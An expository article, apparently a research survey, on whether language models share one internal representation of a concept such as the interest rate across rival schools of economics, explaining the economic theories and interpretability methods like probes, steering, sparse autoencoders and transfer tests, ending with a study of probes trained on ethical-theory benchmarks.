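# Whether language models represent a concept in the same way across rival schools of thought

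## Rival theories of interest and how a model's internal states are read

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time. For each prediction it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the subject of the text. Interpretability, a branch of AI research, tries to work out what these numbers represent. One open question is how models represent concepts that rival schools of thought share but explain differently, such as "justice", "democracy" or "interest". A model trained on the writings of all the schools might have one representation of such a concept for all of them, a separate one for each school, or a shared one whose relations to other concepts change with the viewpoint. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on schools of economics. The relevant experiments compare ethical theories, political sides, languages and personas. The rate of interest is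 still a convenient example, because economists have long argued about it and what they argue about is easy to state.

If a lender hands over $100 today and the borrower repays $105 in a year, the rate of interest is 5 per cent. The American economist Irving Fisher used this example in *The Theory of Interest* (1930) to define the rate as the percentage premium on money at one date in terms of money one year later. The schools accept the arithmetic but disagree about why the premium is above zero.

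### Five explanations of the same 5 per cent

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), based his theory of interest on the proposition that present goods are as a rule worth more than future goods of the same kind and number. He gave three reasons. Some people expect to be better provided for later than they are now. People also undervalue future pleasures and pains. Finally, present goods have a technical advantage, because whoever has them can wait for the larger output of a longer production process. On this view a loan is an exchange in which the lender sells present pounds and the borrower pays in next year's pounds. Because present pounds have a higher market value, the borrower has to add a premium, which Böhm-Bawerk called the agio.

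To show how one market rate arises from many private valuations, Böhm-Bawerk imagined ten people who want present goods and ten who might sell them. The buyers value 100 present units at anything from 102 to 300 of next year's units, and the sellers would accept anything from 99 to 110. Seven pairs can trade, at a price between 106 and 107. Once such a price exists, even people who are indifferent between now and later will refuse to swap 100 present units for 100 future ones, because they can get more on the market. Dealers then bring the premiums for different periods into line. If one-year loans cost 5 per cent and two-year loans cost 20 per cent in total, a dealer can borrow 1,000 for one year, lend it for two, renew his own debt at 5 per cent, and end up receiving 1,200 and owing 1,102½. Böhm-Bawerk excluded risk from his explanation of interest, and counted the extra that a doubtful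 debtor pays as a separate risk premium.

Fisher took over a good deal of this theory. In an earlier book, from 1907, he had called his own account an agio theory in deference to Böhm-Bawerk. He thought it beyond question that the rate is a premium, and that the hard part was explaining what the premium depends on. His answer was impatience to spend income and opportunity to invest it. In his account, as people invest more and postpone their enjoyment, they become more impatient and the remaining investments get poorer. As they spend more, both tendencies reverse. Suppose someone would give up 108 next year to have 100 now. At a market rate of 5 per cent he borrows and spends, which lowers his impatience until it is also 5 per cent. A manufacturer with a project that returns 9 per cent borrows too, and goes on to less profitable projects until the last one returns 5 per cent. At the margin,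 then, i = f = r, where i is the market rate, f each person's rate of impatience and r each person's rate of return on further investment. Fisher insisted that neither impatience nor opportunity alone fixes the rate. The market must also clear and people must repay their debts, and there are as many equations as unknowns only when all these conditions are included.

Dennis Robertson in Britain and Bertil Ohlin in Sweden developed the loanable funds theory in the 1930s. In this theory, the interest rate settles where the supply of funds matches borrowers' demand. The funds come from saving and from banks, which create credit. When banks create more credit, the market rate falls, at least for a time. An older, classical theory left the banks out. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), summed it up as the view that the rate balances the demand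 for investment with the willingness to save. Textbooks often call this older theory "loanable funds" too. Ohlin denied that the rate makes planned saving equal to planned investment and called it simply the price of credit, but *On Keynes's Criticism of the Loanable Funds Theory* (Bertocco, 2009) presents loanable funds as a theory in which saving decisions determine the rate. Fisher does not belong in the loanable funds camp either. A page of the economics blog Uneasy Money, *Archive for the 'loanable-funds theory' Category*, cites his 1907 book for the opinion that "supply and demand of loanable money" is no useful explanation of the rate. Anyone collecting passages to represent "the loanable funds view" in an experiment would first have to separate these different positions.

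Keynes divided what a saver does into two decisions. The saver first chooses how much income to save, then whether to hold those savings as cash, which can be spent at any moment, or as a claim such as a bond or a loan, which ties the money up. Keynes argued that interest originates in the second decision. A person who hoards banknotes saves as much as one who lends, but earns nothing, so the 5 cannot be a return to saving or waiting as such. The borrower pays it because the lender goes without ready money for a year. The rate settles where the public is willing to hold exactly the money that exists. Keynes wrote this as M = L(r), where M is the quantity of money, r is the rate of interest and L is the schedule of how much cash people want at each rate. If 5 per cent satisfies the equation, people would want more cash than exists at 4 per cent and less at 6 per cent.

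The argument depends on uncertainty about future interest rates. If everyone knew them, and rates were positive, lending would always be a better store of wealth than cash. Because nobody knows them, a person who buys long-term debt may have to sell it at a loss when they need cash, and some people will hold cash because of that risk alone.

Karl Marx's *Capital Vol. III* (1894) describes the same contract with one number added. At an average rate of profit of 20 per cent, a man with £100 can make £20 in a year. He lends the £100 to someone who uses it in production, makes the £20 and hands £5 of it to the lender. For Marx, interest is just a special name for this part of the profit, and the profit is surplus value, which workers create without being paid for it. Paying interest therefore adds nothing to the price of the product; it only divides what the employer has already taken. In a later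 chapter, in Part V, Marx traced the rate to competition between capitalists who lend and capitalists who produce, and concluded that if the producers owned all the capital there would be no interest. Loans for consumption are awkward for this account, because they bear interest although the borrower doesn't use the money to make a profit. Marx mentioned them, but as a reason why people mistake interest for something that capital yields by itself. Böhm-Bawerk's account covers such loans without any addition, since a needy borrower values present goods highly.

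The theories differ in the company they give the word and in what they lead one to expect if circumstances change.

| Theory | Concepts tied most closely to interest | A change that would push the rate below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Böhm-Bawerk | Present and future goods, want, foresight, length of production | People come to value future goods more highly |
| Fisher | Impatience, investment opportunity, income over time | People grow more patient, or the good investments run out |
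| Loanable funds | Saving, bank credit, borrowing | Banks extend more credit |
| Keynes | Cash, uncertainty, bonds | The quantity of money rises and the wish to hold cash does not |
| Marx | Profit, surplus value, ownership of capital | Many capitalists turn from producing to lending |

### One concept or several

The schools are all trying to explain the same phenomenon, the extra £5, and they define it in similar ways. Fisher defined the rate of interest as a percentage premium on present money. Keynes called the money rate of interest a percentage excess of a sum contracted for forward delivery. Marx quoted the English economist Thomas Tooke, for whom the rate is the proportional sum that a lender is content to receive, and a borrower to pay, for the use of capital. A reader could use any of these definitions to find the same number in a given contract. The definitions leave the £5 unexplained,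 and some of the schools' explanations are compatible. Marx was mostly concerned with where the £5 comes from and Keynes with what holds the rate at 5 per cent rather than 4 or 6, so someone could accept parts of both without contradiction.

The phenomenon and its explanation are not fully separate, though. In another chapter Keynes wrote that the rate is, by "mere definition", the reward for parting with liquidity, which puts his explanation inside the definition. Böhm-Bawerk and Marx disagree even about what a loan is. Böhm-Bawerk considers it a true exchange in which each side gives an equivalent, while Marx holds that the lender receives no equivalent when he hands the money over, and that there is no exchange. Böhm-Bawerk also disagreed with the German economist Karl Knies, who likened a loan to the hire of a house. Böhm-Bawerk replied that nobody can hire out coal, because the borrower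 burns it and gives back other coal. If a loan really returned the same goods, he argued, one could keep oysters fresh for ten years by lending them out.

Philosophers distinguish between a concept, which the disputants share, and a conception, which is one party's interpretation of it. John Rawls popularized the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), crediting the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Rawls argued that people can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and still disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. In the case of interest, "a premium of 5 on a loan of 100 for a year" belongs to the shared concept, while "the reward for parting with liquidity" belongs to Keynes's conception.

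In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts that people never stop disputing, such as art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept is evaluative, so calling a country democratic normally means praising it. It has several parts, which different people weigh differently. Its users know that others contest their use, and they all trace it back to an exemplar whose authority they accept. Interest fits this description only partly. The loan contract could serve as the exemplar, but "5 per cent" is not a term of praise or blame, even if Marx's account of interest implies exploitation. Moral and political concepts fit much better, and most of the relevant experiments on language models deal with those.

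Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, doubted that a term keeps a common core of meaning across theories that differ deeply enough. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that Newton's mass, which stays constant, and Einstein's, which is convertible with energy, are not the same quantity even at low speeds, where measurements agree. On this view, a term gets its meaning from the other terms in its theory. "Interest" as a part of surplus value and "interest" as a premium on present goods would then be different concepts that share a name.

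There are two standard replies to Kuhn. Hilary Putnam held that speakers can go on referring to the same thing while their theories about it change, as chemists did with water. Donald Davidson argued that people need many shared beliefs before they can disagree about anything. Kuhn later narrowed his claim to small clusters of terms that speakers must learn together, leaving most of the vocabulary common to both sides. The replies have some force in the case of interest, because a Marxist and an Austrian economist can point to the same line of a contract. But these arguments are about what words mean, so they don't establish what a model computes when it processes those words. A network could use two patterns for one meaning, or one pattern for two meanings, if that helped it predict text.

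### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. At this point the list for "interest" is the same in a sentence about loans as in one about an interest in botany. The lists then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then processes each list separately and adds its result to it. Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every token that could come next.

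An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so activations can be near each other or far apart. After a few layers, the activation for "interest" in "the bank lowered its interest" has moved away from the one in the sentence about botany, because attention has added information from the word "bank". A representation of something, such as a concept, is a pattern in activations that carries information about it. The model may or may not use this information in its later computation.

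In models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Keynes thought that interest", the activation at "interest" can therefore carry the information that the view is Keynes's, but in "Interest, Keynes thought" it cannot, because his name comes later. To see how a school of thought affects the model's representation of the concept, an experimenter has to mention the school first or take the activation at a later token. Researchers also usually try many layers and report how the result changes with depth, because early layers tend to represent the words themselves and the last layers tend to represent the likely next token.

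### Directions, probes, steering and features

A researcher can average a model's activations for many sentences about high interest rates, do the same for low rates, and subtract the second average from the first. If the two sets of sentences differ in nothing else, the result is a direction, meaning a line in activation space along which the interest rate increases. A single number gives the position of any new activation along this line. If the method has worked, that number should be higher for a sentence about a loan at 12 per cent than for one about a loan at 2 per cent.

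Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. For directions u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where the top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96; (3, 4) and (4, -3) have a cosine of 0. If a researcher built the high-rate direction once from Keynesian texts and once from Austrian texts, the cosine between the two would be a first measure of how much they share. Intermediate values need some care. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 is far from chance and also a long way from identity.

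A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property. For example, a researcher could take a thousand passages containing the word "interest", half about loans and half about curiosity, and fit a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers so that the weighted sum is high for loans and low for curiosity. These weights form a direction. The researcher then tests the probe on passages that were not used in training. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have found something other than the intended property. If every Keynesian passage in a collection contains the word "liquidity", a probe for Keynesian views may only detect that word. Vocabulary, style or layout that lets a probe succeed in this way is called a surface cue.

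Steering tests whether a direction influences what the model writes. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations at some layer, so that an activation a becomes a + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. If v represents the level of interest rates, a model answering a question about buying a house should start to mention more expensive mortgages and smaller loans. If the answers stay the same, the probe may have detected something that doesn't affect the model's output, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or too small an α. Too large an α usually turns the text into nonsense, so a careful experiment also checks that the model can still write normally.

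Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions. These come from a stock of often many thousands, which the SAE learns from unlabeled activations. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, researchers might label a feature "interest rates" if it is active on central bank announcements, mortgage offers and bond prices. The label is a summary of those texts, and the accuracy of such summaries is a separate question.

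Researchers typically identify and label a direction or feature using one collection of texts, then want to use it elsewhere to monitor a model or steer its behaviour. That is safe only if the representation stays the same. Suppose a bank finds an "interest rates" feature using passages from ordinary textbooks, then uses it to flag every answer in which its model discusses the cost of a loan. If the model has a separate representation for each school, the monitor will miss an answer that describes £5 of interest as the lender's cut of surplus value. If the schools share a representation but its relations to other concepts change, the monitor would catch that answer, but steering would be less predictable. The same push towards "higher interest" could bring up thrift and patience in one conversation and exploitation in another.

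## What counts as a shared representation and how it can be tested

A language model's training texts describe the extra £5 on a loan as an agio, as a reward for parting with liquidity and as a share of surplus value. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a model has something like a concept of a thing when one feature responds to all the descriptions of it. Their main example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of the bridge, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, even when asked about food at McDonald's.

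By this standard, a feature for interest would have to respond to every school's account of the £5, respond only weakly to profit and rent, and affect what the model writes about loans. The standard does not specify how the model represents the school, for which there are four main possibilities.

In additive separation, an activation is the sum of a concept part and a viewpoint part, and neither part depends on the other. Going from Austrian to Keynesian texts then shifts the activations for interest, profit and wages by the same amount in the same direction. A probe that distinguishes interest from profit in Austrian texts should also work in Keynesian texts, and one that distinguishes the schools when they write about interest should also work when they write about profit.

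Alternatively, the model could have a separate representation for each school, as if "interest" were two words with the same spelling. A probe trained to detect the concept in Austrian texts should then do no better than chance on Keynesian ones. Separate representations would be the closest thing in a network to Kuhn's picture of rival theories.

The model could also have a core representation of a concept that is shared between schools, but whose relations to other concepts change with the school. In that case, the interest probe would mostly transfer between schools, but interest would be represented closer to saving in Austrian texts and closer to cash in Keynesian ones.

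Finally, the model may not represent the school at all. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model learns a distinction only if the distinction helps it predict text. The phrase "time preference" may be enough for a model to predict the next few words of an Austrian passage without representing the Austrian school. A probe for the school would then score well on ordinary passages by detecting characteristic wording, but fall to chance on passages that express the same views in other words.

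### Dividing an activation into parts

Suppose a researcher collects many passages for each combination of concept and school, and averages the activations for each combination. The average for concept c and viewpoint v is then

h(c,v) = m + a_c + b_v + i_cv.

Here m is the mean of all the averages. The concept part a_c is the mean for that concept over all the schools, minus m, and the viewpoint part b_v is the mean for that school over all the concepts, minus m. The interaction i_cv is the remainder. There is only one way to divide the averages into these parts because the concept parts sum to zero, as do the viewpoint parts. Otherwise one could add a constant to every concept part and subtract it from every viewpoint part without changing their sum, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows for the additive case.

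Statisticians call this method two-way analysis of variance. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) applied it to several language models, using a token's position in place of the viewpoint and the text it came from in place of the concept. The average cosine between the position parts and the text parts was about 0.05 in GPT-2 and between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2. But a low cosine does not establish additive separation, because the interaction can be large even when the two sets of parts are at right angles.

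An invented example in two dimensions makes the difference easier to see. In the additive version, the average activations are:

- interest in Austrian texts: (3, 1)
- interest in Keynesian texts: (3, -1)
- profit in Austrian texts: (1, 1)
- profit in Keynesian texts: (1, -1)

The mean is (2, 0). The concept part is (1, 0) for interest and (-1, 0) for profit, and the viewpoint part is (0, 1) for the Austrians and (0, -1) for the Keynesians. Adding the matching concept and viewpoint parts to the mean gives each of the four points exactly, so the interaction is zero. A researcher who had no Keynesian passages on profit could predict the missing average by taking Austrian profit, adding Keynesian interest and subtracting Austrian interest, which gives (1, -1). Word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" work the same way. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings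 and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) shows that such analogies hold exactly when the interaction is zero.

Exchanging the two profit points puts Austrian profit at (1, -1) and Keynesian profit at (1, 1). In this crossed example, the mean and the concept parts are the same as before, but each school now averages (2, 0), so the viewpoint parts are zero. The interaction is (0, 1) for Austrian interest and Keynesian profit, and (0, -1) for the other two combinations. Each point's squared distance from the mean is 2, with 1 from the concept part and 1 from the interaction, so the interaction accounts for half the variation. Predicting Keynesian profit from the other three points now gives (1, -3), far from its actual position at (1, 1).

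| Test | Additive example | Crossed example |
|---|---|---|
| School probe trained on interest, tested on profit | Right for both schools | Wrong for both schools |
| Concept probe that uses the first coordinate | Right for both schools | Right for both schools |
| Concept probe trained on Austrian points, tested on Keynesian points | Right for both concepts | Undecided for both concepts |
| Cosine between the two schools' interest-minus-profit vectors | 1 | 0 |

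The two concept probes disagree in the crossed example because of how the researcher trains them. A probe trained only on the Austrian points would naturally use the direction from (1, -1) to (3, 1), with a boundary halfway between them. Both Keynesian points fall exactly on that boundary, so the probe cannot separate them. Training on points from both schools would find the first coordinate, which works for both. A probe may therefore fail to transfer even though the schools share a direction that represents the concept.

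A researcher who tested only the first coordinate would report that the schools share the distinction between interest and profit. Another who compared the schools' interest-minus-profit vectors, (2, 2) and (2, -2), would find them at right angles and report that the schools share nothing. Both would have measured correctly. The Austrian points lie on one diagonal and the Keynesian points on the other, so a shared coordinate plus an interaction describes the data as well as a separate axis for each school does.

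Testing more concepts would help to decide whether the schools share a representation. If wages and rent fell at matching places on the two diagonals, the schools would at least share an arrangement of concepts. More dimensions, however, make it easier to find a probe that works. Four averages in a space of thousands of dimensions will rarely lie in one plane, and when they don't, a linear probe can separate them under any labelling. A concept probe trained on all the schools together can therefore succeed without any shared representation. Trager and colleagues give a stricter criterion, the number of dimensions that the averages span. For ten concepts and five schools, this number is at most 9 + 4 = 13 if each average is the sum of a concept part and a school part, and it can be up to 49 otherwise.

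### Transfer, relations and swaps

A researcher can test a concept probe across schools by training it on one school's passages and testing it on another's, then swapping the two. Neuroscientists call this test score cross-condition generalization performance. They often report it with a parallelism score, which measures how well the directions for one distinction agree under different conditions. Zeng and Wang (2026) calculated both scores for Llama and Qwen models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. In their task, a model answers "left" or "right" to nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq", and the text then shows whether the answer was correct. At times all the correct answers reverse without notice. After one mistake, a model could infer the reversal and change its answers to all the words, or it could relearn the words one by one.

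In sessions where models inferred the reversal, their activations had more of the structure that lets a probe transfer, especially in the middle and higher layers. Further training on the task raised parallelism by about 33 per cent and transfer by about 13 per cent. When Zeng and Wang trained models to have this structure in the higher layers, the models inferred the reversal 2.7 times as often. This is better evidence than a correlation that the structure helps models make the inference, but the task used nonsense words, which lack the vocabulary and associations that come with a school of economics.

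A school probe needs to be tested on concepts absent from its training. A researcher might train it on Austrian and Keynesian passages about interest, wages and money, then test it on passages about profit. If it succeeds, it has found something common to the school's treatments of different subjects. A score far below chance means that the same direction is in use with its ends reversed, as in the crossed example. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a case of this in people. A classifier learned to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen. For prey the person had not chosen, it scored 0.32, which was also far outside the range for shuffled labels.

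Relations among concepts can be compared in two ways. One is to subtract profit from interest within each school and take the cosine between the results, as in the table. The other is to measure the distance between every pair of concepts within each school and check whether the two lists of distances agree. The two methods can give different results. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model uses the first two of four coordinates for Austrian texts and the last two for Keynesian texts. Interest is (3, 1, 0, 0) in Austrian texts and (0, 0, 3, 1) in Keynesian texts, and profit is (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The cosine between the difference vectors is 0 and no probe trained on one school will work on the other, but the distance between interest and profit is 2 in both schools.

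If the schools share a core representation of interest but relate it differently to other concepts, the interest probe should transfer between schools, while its distances from other concepts should differ as the theories suggest, with interest nearer to cash in Keynesian passages. The difference between the schools should also be larger than the difference between two random halves of one school's passages.

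None of these comparisons establishes that the model uses what the researcher has found. To test this, the researcher can replace the viewpoint part of a representation and keep the concept part. In the additive example, replacing the Austrian part (0, 1) with the Keynesian part (0, -1) moves interest from (3, 1) to (3, -1), which is its position in Keynesian texts. In the crossed example, both viewpoint parts are zero, so the swap changes nothing. The researcher could instead measure the shift from Austrian to Keynesian on interest, which is (0, -2), and apply it to profit. But this moves profit to (1, -3), further from its Keynesian position than where it started.

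A more flexible method, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, express as a formula, learns where to make the swap:

new activation = Rᵀ[(I - Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source].

The rotation R is meant to place the viewpoint in a few coordinates, which Π selects. The method replaces the base passage's values for those coordinates with the source passage's, then rotates back. If the base is an Austrian passage on interest and the source is a Keynesian passage on profit, the model should continue with a Keynesian account of interest. If it starts to write about profit, the selected coordinates also contain the concept. Researchers have made similar swaps between concepts and languages. Removing a direction is less informative than a swap. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether that direction is necessary.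 The same information may lie along other directions that a new probe could find.

### Ruling out surface cues

A probe that identifies schools of thought could pass a transfer test just by detecting words that each school uses on every subject. The simplest check is to paraphrase the test passages without changing the views they express, which causes some probes for ethical theories to fail.

A researcher can also remove each school's characteristic vocabulary, such as "time preference", "liquidity" and "surplus value", but these terms are also part of the theories. If accuracy falls after the researcher removes "time preference" from a passage, the probe may have depended on the phrase, or the passage may no longer contain the Austrian explanation. A better test replaces the phrase with a plain description, such as "people would rather have things sooner than later".

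A probe may also detect differences in author or period. One trained on Böhm-Bawerk and Keynes could just be telling a Victorian translation apart from British prose of the 1930s. Testing on authors absent from the training passages reduces this risk. Comparing the probe with a word-count baseline also helps. This baseline is a classifier that uses counts of each word in a passage instead of the model's activations. If it scores 95 per cent and the probe 96, the probe adds almost nothing to what can be predicted from vocabulary alone. The baseline should be tested on the same paraphrases and unseen authors as the probe.

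Even with suitable texts, a probe can learn a task by memorizing examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a gap of only 4.5. Hewitt and Liang called this gap selectivity. The more powerful probe was less selective, so its high accuracy was weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

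*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because real tags depend on context, so that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control is memorization, which makes it an odd comparison for a natural task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe, and low selectivity alone doesn't prove that the probe learned the task without help from the representation.

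The method is most useful when the random labels depend on whatever might distort the probe's results. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a text. Some positions have a higher success rate than others, so one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes with the real labels scored higher than those with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For schools of economics, the distorting factor would often be the author. A researcher could randomly assign each author to one of two invented schools, then test the probe on new passages by the same authors. If the probe did almost as well with the invented schools as with the real ones, it might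 only be detecting who wrote each passage.

### Describing a school and speaking as its adherent

The sentence "Keynes held that interest is the reward for parting with liquidity" describes a view without asserting it, so an Austrian could write it and then argue against the view, as Böhm-Bawerk did with Knies's view of loans. Without "Keynes held that", the sentence would assert the view. A model could represent which school a passage is about, which school its writer belongs to, and which school's view the next sentence is likely to express. In a Keynesian textbook these are usually the same, so a probe trained on such books may detect any of the three.

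To separate a passage's subject from its writer's school, an experimenter needs passages in which the two differ, such as a Keynesian's fair summary of the Austrian theory and an Austrian's fair summary of the Keynesian one. If a probe classifies the Austrian's summary as Keynesian, it is tracking the subject. If it classifies that summary as Austrian, it is tracking the writer's school, or perhaps the writer's style. Because style could explain the result, this test also needs writers who are absent from the training passages.

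Instructions to the model raise the same problem. A researcher can ask the model to explain the Keynesian theory of interest or to answer as a Keynesian economist, and both requests bring up cash and uncertainty. A question that mentions neither interest nor Keynes, such as whether a government should borrow in a recession, shows the difference more clearly. Steering with a direction for the subject might make the model mention Keynes, while steering with a direction for adopting his viewpoint should change what it recommends. Findings about how a model describes a school don't necessarily apply to how it argues for one, since it might store a separate neutral description of each school but use a single representation of interest when arguing for any of them.

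### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these tests assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent properties along straight directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions. In the subspace version, pairs of words that differ in one property have parallel difference vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". In the measurement version, a linear probe can predict the property. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the property without changing others. Park and colleagues proved that the three versions correspond to one another in a model's last layer, given a suitable way of measuring angles, and found such directions for a variety of concepts in Llama 2.

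Their argument is about properties that can vary independently. Language and gender can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Interest and school can too, as long as each school has an account of interest. But surplus value has no place in Keynes's theory, so an experiment that included it would have either no Keynesian passages on it or only passages in which Keynesians describe what Marx thought.

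The hypothesis that language models represent features linearly has clear exceptions. Lee and colleagues list studies in which models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. Not all features are linear, then, but the weaker claim that some are is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, the layer, the feature and the texts, and state whether they claim that the activations contain the information or that the model uses it.

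They also describe how the choice of feature decided the result for OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent reached 99 per cent. A stone's colour depends on the combination of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. The school also depends on a combination in the crossed example, where no straight line separates the Austrian points from the Keynesian ones. A school probe may therefore fail because the model uses a different distinction, from which one could still work out the school.

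Angles are also a difficulty because, as Park and colleagues point out, training doesn't fix them in the last layer. One can transform the activations there and compensate in the next step without changing any prediction. Stretching the second coordinate of the crossed example by a factor of three changes the cosine between the interest-minus-profit vectors from 0 to -0.8 and raises the interaction's share of the variation from half to nine tenths. An interaction of exactly zero would stay zero. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects. After the same stretch, a shift of (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must change to (1, 1/3) to give the same readings. So even if a probe works well, adding its weights to an activation may not steer the model. Yao and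 colleagues also note that the possible transformations depend on where in the network one takes the activations, so the problem is more serious in some places than in others.

Right angles are weak evidence, since random directions usually have a cosine near 0 too. A post on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, challenged the significance of the right angles that Park and colleagues reported. A cosine near 0 between the direction for interest and the direction for the Austrian school could mean that the model separates the two, or only that they are unrelated.

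Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that a sum of concepts can't represent structure. The sum of 2, 1 and 7 is the same in any order, and a sum of "Keynes", "Austrians" and "criticize" doesn't show who criticizes whom. They suggest that models bind each item to a role by multiplying every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's vector, and then add up the results. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", this scheme accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the activations of three language models and more than 90 per cent in models built to represent whole sentences. These sentences all had the same simple form, so it isn't clear how well the scheme would describe a page of economics.

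If a model bound concepts to schools like this, its representations could resemble the four-coordinate example, in which interest is always (3, 1) and the school determines which two coordinates hold those values. The interaction would be large and probes wouldn't transfer, but interest would still have a recoverable representation common to the schools. A researcher could check for this by fitting a linear map from Austrian to Keynesian activations on some concepts and testing it on others.

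## Probes trained on rival ethical theories

Ethical theories often give different reasons for the same verdict. Deontologists judge an act by the rule it follows, utilitarians by the welfare it produces and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses, but all of them may conclude that it is wrong to deceive a friend. A model could use one representation of "wrong" for all the theories or a separate one for each. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) used probes to investigate this in six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

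Xu and colleagues took their cases from ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It has separate subsets for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. The subsets contain different situations, and Xu and colleagues asked a different question for each subset.

| Subset | What the model reads | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A situation and an excuse | Should this scenario occur? |
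| Utilitarianism | Two situations, one more pleasant than the other | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | Someone's behaviour and a character trait | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Justice | A situation that raises a question of fairness | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense morality | An everyday action | Is this morally acceptable? |

Every prompt offered the answers A and B. None named a theory, since the name would have been a surface cue. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and trained one linear probe per subset to predict the correct answer. A "deontology probe" in this study therefore separates the cases in the deontology subset that should be answered yes from those that should be answered no. It doesn't detect deontological thinking. The economic equivalent would be a probe trained to tell high interest rates from low ones in Austrian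 texts and then tested on Keynesian texts.

### Accuracy and transfer

In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe was about 95 per cent accurate on new virtue cases and the utilitarian probe about 84 per cent accurate on new utilitarian cases, with the other three probes in between. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four subsets. The results form a five-by-five matrix, with a row for each training subset and a column for each test subset. The diagonal entries show each probe's accuracy on its own subset, and the other 20 entries measure transfer.

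All of a model's entries in the matrix come from one layer, 65 per cent of the way through the model (layer 52 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). All five probes worked well by that depth. Transfer also peaked around there in every model and declined towards the last layers, so the matrix shows transfer near its highest.

The deontology probe was 67 per cent accurate on virtue cases, but the commonsense probe was 51 per cent accurate on justice cases, about as good as guessing. The pattern differed in other models. In Mistral-7B, probes from the other subsets scored near chance on virtue, although the virtue probe did moderately well elsewhere. Virtue was also the outlier in both the small and the large Qwen model. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the commonsense probe failed on every other subset. Xu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese training may explain this, but the Qwen models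 also come from a Chinese company, Alibaba, and their probes failed in a different pattern.

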